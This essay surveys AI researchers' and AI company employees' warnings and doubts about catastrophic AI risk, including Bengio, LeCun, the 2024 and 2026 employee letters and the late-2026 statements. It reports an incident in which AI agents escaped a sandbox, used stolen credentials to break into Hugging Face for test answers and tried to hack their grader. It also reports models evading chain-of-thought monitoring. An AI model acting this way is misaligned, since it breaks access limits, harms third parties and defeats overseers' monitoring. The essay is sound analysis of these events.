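Bengio described his change of mind in unusual detail in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, published in August 2023. For most of a career that began in 1986, he wrote, he did not think about harmful uses of his work because its results were so far from human abilities. He had read a draft of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* and understood the argument about losing control of AI intellectually, but it did not change his belief that AI research was on a good course.

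Many sceptics still give the reasons he had at the time. Human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory performed so poorly that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He also thought that if human-level AI would work quite differently from current methods, nobody could design safety measures for it yet. He thought it was good that some people studied AI safety, but he carried on with his own research.

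When ChatGPT appeared, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed than he had expected to be, because it had largely mastered language. GPT-4 was better at deliberate reasoning, apparently with little change apart from more computing power, longer training and more or better data. This was awkward for Bengio, who had argued in his papers that such reasoning needed ingredients that were still missing and had spent over two years on a method that might supply them. He was now 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years, between 2028 and 2043.

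He signed the March letter, began to read more about AI safety, and concluded from his reading that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

Bengio thinks he avoided this conclusion partly for emotional reasons. "Most of us want to see ourselves as fundamentally good," he writes, and researchers who accept the danger have to ask whether their life's work has done harm, so reassuring arguments are more comfortable. He told TIME that the realization was like learning you had been building a bomb. He also often thought of his 20-month-old grandchild, and some days he wished he could dismiss the subject.

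Even so, Bengio objected to how journalists described him. The BBC reported in a headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work, and *Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks*, an item in the newsletter of Andrew Ng's education company, repeated the claim. Bengio says he never told anyone this. He had said, more mildly, that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built an identity around doing good.

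Bengio's psychological account explains why an intelligent person might resist a true warning, but it can't show that this warning is true. A critic could tell an equally plausible story about a famous scientist who finds a new sense of purpose in raising the alarm. Bengio admits that biases probably still affect his thinking, and asks people on both sides to examine the feelings behind their certainty. He adds that scientists should avoid claims they can't support, while decision-makers should take precautions when unsure. He recounts that in 1939 Enrico Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the 10% possibility of a chain reaction, while Leo Szilard thought it was to assume that one would happen and prepare.

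By September 2026, Yoshua Bengio was saying that humanity was "losing control" of AI, according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). He called the destruction of humanity an extreme possibility, said that shutting down a banking system would also be very serious, and wanted treaties like those on nuclear weapons. His nonprofit LawZero, which tries to build trustworthy AI, received CAN$300 million from Canada and Germany that week. So Bengio also has an organisation whose funding depends partly on people sharing his view of the danger, though he held that view before he had the organisation.

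### Those who were not persuaded

*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports comments LeCun made in October 2026. A Korean article, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), gives the reasons he stated in Seoul that month. He said that today's AI is not clever enough to control humanity, and that outside mathematics and programming it mostly reproduces knowledge people already have. He also said that AI will improve gradually, field by field, so no superhuman machine will suddenly appear. He thinks developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft if suitable standards are in place, and he opposes slowing down.

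The exception for mathematics and programming is large because AI researchers rely heavily on both. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio argues that matching the best AI researchers would be enough to make AI dangerous, even if it fell short of humans in other ways, because a company could run hundreds of thousands of copies and greatly speed up its own progress. LeCun thinks AI needs a new design to understand the physical world, but an AI that can do research might help find that design.

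The comparison with jets brings out a deeper disagreement about whether people could learn from AI accidents in time. Aircraft became safe partly because engineers studied crashes and corrected their mistakes. Hinton says people would get no second chance if AI took over. LeCun can answer that gradual progress will produce small accidents first, as it did in aviation. The strength of that answer depends largely on whether the early accidents resemble the later ones closely enough for engineers to learn the right lesson from them.

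An accident in July 2026 suggests that the two sides may draw different lessons anyway. A swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that take actions on their own, broke into the software platform Hugging Face without permission. Hinton called this the kind of thing that had been science fiction a few years earlier. In *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, Constantin (2026) reports that LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test such programs. Better sandboxes would help keep agents from getting out, but a leak doesn't explain why these agents then attacked someone else's computers.

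LeCun left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which works on a different type of AI, so he benefits if people believe that language models have reached their limits. But he already held these views at Meta, so the new company can't have caused them.

Ng made his best argument on Twitter after the May 2023 statement, when he wrote that AI would help to deal with pandemics, climate change and asteroids, so people who wanted humanity to survive should want it to develop faster. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median estimates put AI at less than half of the risk of extinction by 2100. If those estimates are right, faster AI could make humanity safer, provided it removed most of the other risks and added little of its own. It could not do so if Hinton's estimates are right, because AI would account for nearly all of the danger. In 2026 Ng was still calling the warnings science fiction.

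Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts the conception of intelligence that the warnings rely on. In the New York Times in 2019, she argued that a machine with greater general intelligence than people would be unlikely to lack the common sense to see that a solution was disastrous for them. Russell's reply to Brooks, that a machine might understand the harm and carry on, applies to her argument too. In June 2023 she and LeCun debated Bengio and Max Tegmark in Toronto, where she called the existential threat speculative. In *Science* in 2025, she still considered it an open question whether the newest models really reason. Bengio considers such questions a distraction in this debate because he thinks the danger depends on what AI can achieve, whether or not it thinks as people do.

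Researchers who study present harms criticized the March 2023 letter more sharply. The first work it cites as evidence of AI's risks is a 2021 paper on language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. Within days, the four publicly rejected the letter. They wrote that it focused on imaginary powerful minds and ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power in a few hands.

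People have also asked Bengio to stop talking about catastrophe because it takes attention from human rights violations. He replies that nobody asks campaigners to keep quiet about climate change for the sake of child labourers. He also thinks the two groups should be allies, since both want public oversight of AI companies. Such an alliance works well for laws that cover both kinds of harm, but less well when a parliament has time for only one bill or a university has money for only one post. Signing a statement about extinction can also be a way to avoid harder changes, since it doesn't require a professor to fix a biased system in their own laboratory.

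### What changed their minds

New capabilities seem to have mattered most in changing these scientists' minds. Bengio read one of the best versions of the argument for AI risk in 2019 and carried on as before. He changed his mind in 2023, after seeing ChatGPT and GPT-4, though the argument may have prepared him to interpret what he saw. Hinton's argument about digital copies also became urgent to him only once the models were good.

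Colleagues also influenced these changes of mind. Bengio uses Hinton's argument to explain his own conclusion, so the two cases are not independent evidence. Being free to speak affected the timing of Hinton's statements more than his beliefs. Bengio, a university professor, could sign an open letter in March, while Hinton waited until he had left Google before speaking publicly.

LeCun had the same evidence, heard the same arguments and debated Bengio, a friend, many times. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), Bengio told US senators that all three prizewinners had revised their estimates of when AI would reach human-level competence. If that is right, LeCun changed his forecast and still saw no risk of extinction. The three therefore disagree about both when such machines will come and whether people will be able to control them.

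### Famous cases and the whole field

The prizewinners Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are a tiny sample of AI researchers, chosen for work they did decades ago, though journalists have good reasons to interview them. The most quotable people also tend to have the most definite opinions. Field illustrates the range of views with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero.

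Nearly half of the 2023 ESPAI respondents who were asked about AI advances gave at least 10%, the lower end of Hinton's range. He is less typical of senior researchers, since respondents with the longest experience in their field were somewhat less worried than the rest.

Bengio changed his mind more than the average researcher did. ESPAI's respondents also gave earlier dates in 2023, but their median estimates of the risk did not change. LeCun resembles the field more than Bengio does in not having revised his estimate of the risk, although his estimate is zero and the typical respondent's is 5%.

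## Warnings from employees of AI companies

Geoffrey Hinton waited until he had left Google to warn the public about AI. The choice is harder for less famous employees, who see new systems before outsiders do but can lose their salary, shares or career for speaking about them.

### A right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They listed risks ranging from entrenched inequality to a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". They gave no dates or probabilities and spent most of the letter explaining why people in their position rarely spoke out.

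Confidentiality agreements stopped staff from raising concerns with anyone except the company. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, but many of these risks were unregulated and so broke no law. Some signatories also feared retaliation, which they said had happened before in the industry.

They asked companies for four commitments. The first was not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money that people had already earned. The second was to set up an anonymous channel for raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. The third was to let staff raise concerns openly with the same bodies and the public, as long as trade secrets were protected. The fourth was not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

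Six of the eight signatories who had left their companies gave their names. Of the five who still worked at one, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name, while the other four, all at OpenAI, signed anonymously. Thirteen signatures can't show how common these views were, but the pattern is what we would expect if speaking publicly is risky for current employees.

### Pacing the Frontier

Two years later, more than a thousand employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, gives the full text. The signatories wrote that AI companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that there was "a real risk" of progress outrunning people's ability to understand or control the results. They said that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone, and that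 nobody had the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the workers wanted the option of a slowdown later, with a neutral party able to check that every company was obeying the same rules. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, unlike the signatories of the March 2023 letter, who wanted a six-month pause.

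The break-in at Hugging Face that month had alarmed many of the employees. Nolan reports that two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped a test environment through a previously unknown flaw and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems in search of the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. The incident is a real example of Norbert Wiener's old worry that a machine would pursue its stated goal without serving the purpose behind it, which he illustrated with a hypothetical bottle factory.

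The signatories disagreed about what should happen next. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Vie McCoy opposed stopping and hoped for a galaxy shared with many superintelligences. Another colleague, Micah Carroll, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban.

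thezvi considers the vagueness deliberate and wise, since it let all of them sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called it soft-pedalling. Experts disagree, he wrote, about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%, and a bridge in that condition would close at once. He also complained that "emerging risks" could mean either this summer's break-ins or machines that replace humanity.

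As with the earlier letters, a signature is weak evidence of the signer's P(doom). But unlike the one-sentence statement of May 2023, this text names a cause, so someone who thought automated AI research was decades away would have had little reason to sign.

### Who signed, and who withheld a name

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list on the day of publication. It had 1,134 signatories, of whom 867 gave their names and 267 did not. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. They included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Amodei, Chris Olah and John Schulman, who all signed, had been three of the six authors of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that kept its distance from extreme scenarios. The total later reached 1,324, according to Willison.

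The signatories include a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer, so the list is not a sample of AI researchers. They are also a minority of company staff. thezvi quotes a calculation by Andrew Trask, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by that evening, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These shares are rough, partly because some of the Google signatories work in other parts of Google. Many employees may not have heard of the statement on its first day, and the views of the 96% who had not signed are unknown.

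Of the signatories, 24% signed anonymously. Fear of their employers is the obvious explanation, though a weaker one than in 2024, because Amodei himself had signed and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement within a day or so. Some people may have signed before they knew that, and others may have worried about the reactions of strangers online or future employers.

A list of names alone would have understated the support. Even the full count, including anonymous signers, may understate it, since a cautious employee might not trust a website to keep their name secret. Among signers who were current employees, the share who stayed anonymous fell from four in five in 2024 to about one in four in 2026, which suggests that speaking had become easier. But the 2026 statement also criticised no company, so signers had less to fear.

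### September 2026

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in his essay *An Alien Mind* (6 September 2026) that internal results gave him "a strong expectation" that progress could continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement. He gave no probability of catastrophe. He concluded that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

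His reasons were technical. OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading their chains of thought, the reasoning they write down before they act. Pachocki reported that this was becoming less reliable because models were getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and could do more without writing anything down. He also said the strongest argument for continuing quickly was that people will need powerful, well-aligned AI to defend themselves against other AI.

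Two days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) reports him saying that Anthropic was racing because it believed it was the only responsible laboratory. Coxon told CNN that he was afraid of AI that makes itself more intelligent, not of today's models, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

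Coxon also wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Washington Times (2026) quotes him as saying that many executives and senior researchers choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press, but that he hears "the same people express fear privately." If he is right, the companies' public statements understate what their staff believe, rather than exaggerating it as people who call the warnings hype suppose.

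Coxon's account was one man's report of private conversations, but colleagues quickly supported it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Anna Wang, who had worked at Google DeepMind before Anthropic, called the fear "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Their replies are good evidence that the fear was common, but weaker evidence that executives were hiding it.

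On 9 September Paul Christiano, another *Concrete Problems* author and formerly head of alignment at OpenAI, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. AInauten's *OpenAI not on track to reduce risk of ‘catastrophic’ loss of control* reports that he announced at the same time that the company was not on track to reduce the risk of a catastrophic loss of control to an acceptable level. Daily Maverick's *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026) reports that a former Google DeepMind employee said on 14 September that AI could "kill all humans" and that time might be running out. At the end of the month the nonprofit Palisade Research released video testimonials from current and former staff of AI companies, including Nanda.

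Newspapers tended to report all this as a single warning, but the speakers were talking about different events and periods.

| Person | Position | Outcome | Probability | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Left Anthropic on 8 September | AI "could kill us all" | None given | By the end of the decade |
| Hubinger | Anthropic, alignment science | Human extinction | Over 10% | Within the next decade |
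| Nanda | Google DeepMind, research scientist | Human extinction | At least 10% | None given |
| Christiano | OpenAI foundation, board member | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | "Meaningful risk" | "The very near term" |
| Pachocki | OpenAI, chief scientist | AI increasingly drives its own development | "Likely" | The next few years |

Chivers (2026) quotes Christiano in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, and The Jerusalem Post reports Nanda's estimate in *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

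Hubinger endorsed Coxon's post, but his ten-year period runs to 2036, while Coxon's decade ends around 2030. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, only about four of the ten percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. Hubinger may well think the risk is uneven, but his figure is not an estimate for Coxon's date. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who called the pace "frankly terrifying", said he didn't know his own probability of literal extinction.

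Estimates of 10% or more were already common in the 2023 ESPAI, but those answers included permanent disempowerment and covered a century or more, whereas Hubinger meant extinction alone within ten years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside a laboratory 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but an airline passenger who heard the same number from Boeing's head of safety would get off the plane. Getting off would be reasonable even if the 10% expressed only great uncertainty about whether the plane would crash.

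### Amodei's essay

According to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026), Amodei published his own call for a slowdown on Saturday 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that two things had convinced him over the previous few months. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them.

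That incident did little economic damage, but Amodei argued that a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could do a great deal. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gave no probability for this.

He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they could check its safety work. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

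Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could hardly act or deceive, so studying them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. The models of 2026 can misbehave in ways worth studying, so he expects an extra year or two to be very useful. This is a reasonable case for slowing down later, but a supporter of the 2023 letter could answer that if governments had started building the tools for a slowdown then, they would have them now.

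Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, quickly agreed with Amodei. He had already spoken in July of a "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Yet both men's companies released new models in September. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies' version of pacing was "don't speed up a lot", and that they overstated how much of the problem was coordination. A company that thinks its work is very dangerous can slow down by itself. Amodei would reply that if a careful company falls behind, careless ones take the lead, but Coxon blamed this same reasoning for the race.

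In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considered stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable. He also rejected the view of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the risk depends on what builders and governments do. In 2025 he had told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". That estimate is compatible with his later view if it included a guess about how people would behave, as most people's P(doom) presumably does.

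### Dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

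The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both sides could be partly right. A researcher can have a good reason to talk to an evaluator and still send something the rules forbid, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who annoy it. Outsiders can't decide between the accounts without knowing what the three shared. Support for "Pacing the Frontier" is an unlikely cause, because OpenAI's head of safety and its chief scientist had signed it too.

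The case is covered by the 2024 signatories' request for a protected way to raise concerns with an independent organisation that has the right expertise. If colleagues concluded that contacting evaluators was risky, fewer warnings from OpenAI staff after October would not mean that they had become less worried.

### Doubts about unreleased models

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

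OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and said it might slow down or hold back. A model that helps with research inside a company can cause harm even if no customer ever uses it, as the unreleased model at Hugging Face did.

The report gives no percentage for "many employees" and doesn't show how opinion divided between the two companies or between their safety teams and other staff. But unlike the September warnings, the employees' opinion was about systems they had already tested, so it required much less foresight than predicting when superintelligence will arrive.

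### Marketing, selection and shared beliefs

Many readers saw Hubinger's post as fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from a public offering that could value it at $2 trillion. Drake Thomas, a colleague, replied that he would burn his shares "in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo fairly asked whether he and his colleagues would really do so once the offering brought in billions, since making the promise required no sacrifice.

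What the employees wrote is better evidence that they weren't advertising than what they offered to give up, because companies rarely advertise that they have no plan for controlling their next product. Anthropic's spokesperson sounded much more like an advertiser, telling CNBC that the company built models with some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Anthropic also planned to warn investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but companies list every danger they can think of in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

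Self-interest is easier to see in the policies AI companies favor than in the fears their employees express. A limit on every company's speed benefits whichever company is ahead, and Amodei himself counts it as an advantage that coordinated pacing would not require companies to give up their commercial lead. The New York politician Alex Bores accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he cited OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. OpenAI answered that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require. Lobbying is good evidence of a company's priorities, but it provides little evidence about researchers who have no control over it.

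Self-selection is a stronger objection. In his November essay, Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits chose it because of some responsible practice, so its staff were probably more worried than most before they saw any secret model. That would help explain why Anthropic's share of signatories was about five times Google DeepMind's. Company researchers were also more confident than academics of rapid progress in the 2025 interviews by Field and colleagues. But selection also works in the other direction. People who come to find the work unacceptable leave, as Coxon did, which makes the remaining staff calmer on average. Also, not everyone who spoke was hired to work on risks. Coxon trained models, and Pachocki runs research at a company that is trying to automate research.

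A third possibility is that employees are repeating one another. Hubinger wrote that "we" believe AI could kill everyone, and Wang described the mood among her peers. If twenty colleagues formed their estimates in the same conversations, their twenty estimates may contain little more information than one. Lichtenberg applies Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it. Coxon's post got more than 100 million views, while a very similar resignation post by Jan Leike of OpenAI got 6.1 million in 2024. Lichtenberg suspects that public anger about data centres had made people more receptive to Coxon's post, and points out that a cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one.

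A cascade may explain why so many employees posted in the same week, but it can't explain where their beliefs came from, since Pachocki's essay appeared two days before Coxon's post and Nanda had signed the 2024 letter. Company culture doesn't always encourage alarm, either. In the Palisade videos, employees complained that their companies celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution.

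### How these forecasts differ from the old ones

Many of these warnings cover months or years, whereas Good and Bostrom looked decades ahead. Amodei's window of 6 to 12 months ends between March and September 2027. Several of the September statements are not long-range forecasts, which may be one reason researchers who disliked such forecasts were willing to make these statements.

The warnings also name causes that people can examine, which partly answers Rodney Brooks's complaint that people could give an imagined superintelligence any power they liked. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had particular abilities and limits. Pachocki notes that they followed a rule against manipulating people while violating the spirit of other rules, which nobody could have learned from a thought experiment. Whether chains of thought are becoming less informative is also something engineers can measure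 and sceptics can dispute.

Extinction is still a forecast, which assumes that AI will greatly speed up its own development, that these systems' faults will remain, and that people will fail to stop the result. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that critics doubted the first assumption when Anthropic raised it in June. Pachocki bases his confidence in that assumption on internal results, so outsiders cannot check some of his evidence.

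People who build AI systems do not necessarily forecast their progress well. In 1957 Herbert Simon knew the world's best AI programs because he had helped write them. He was predicting success, but like the insiders who now predict trouble, he extended a few years of fast progress into the future. Amodei's forecast is more plausible in one respect, because it requires much less new invention than Simon's did.

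Amodei's forecast will be hard to score. He wrote that a swarm of agents *could* be capable of taking over the internet, so he would not be refuted if no takeover happened in 2027. The agents might have lacked the ability, had it and behaved well, or tried and been stopped by better defences. Outside evaluators with access to the companies' internal tests would have a better chance than the public of knowing which.
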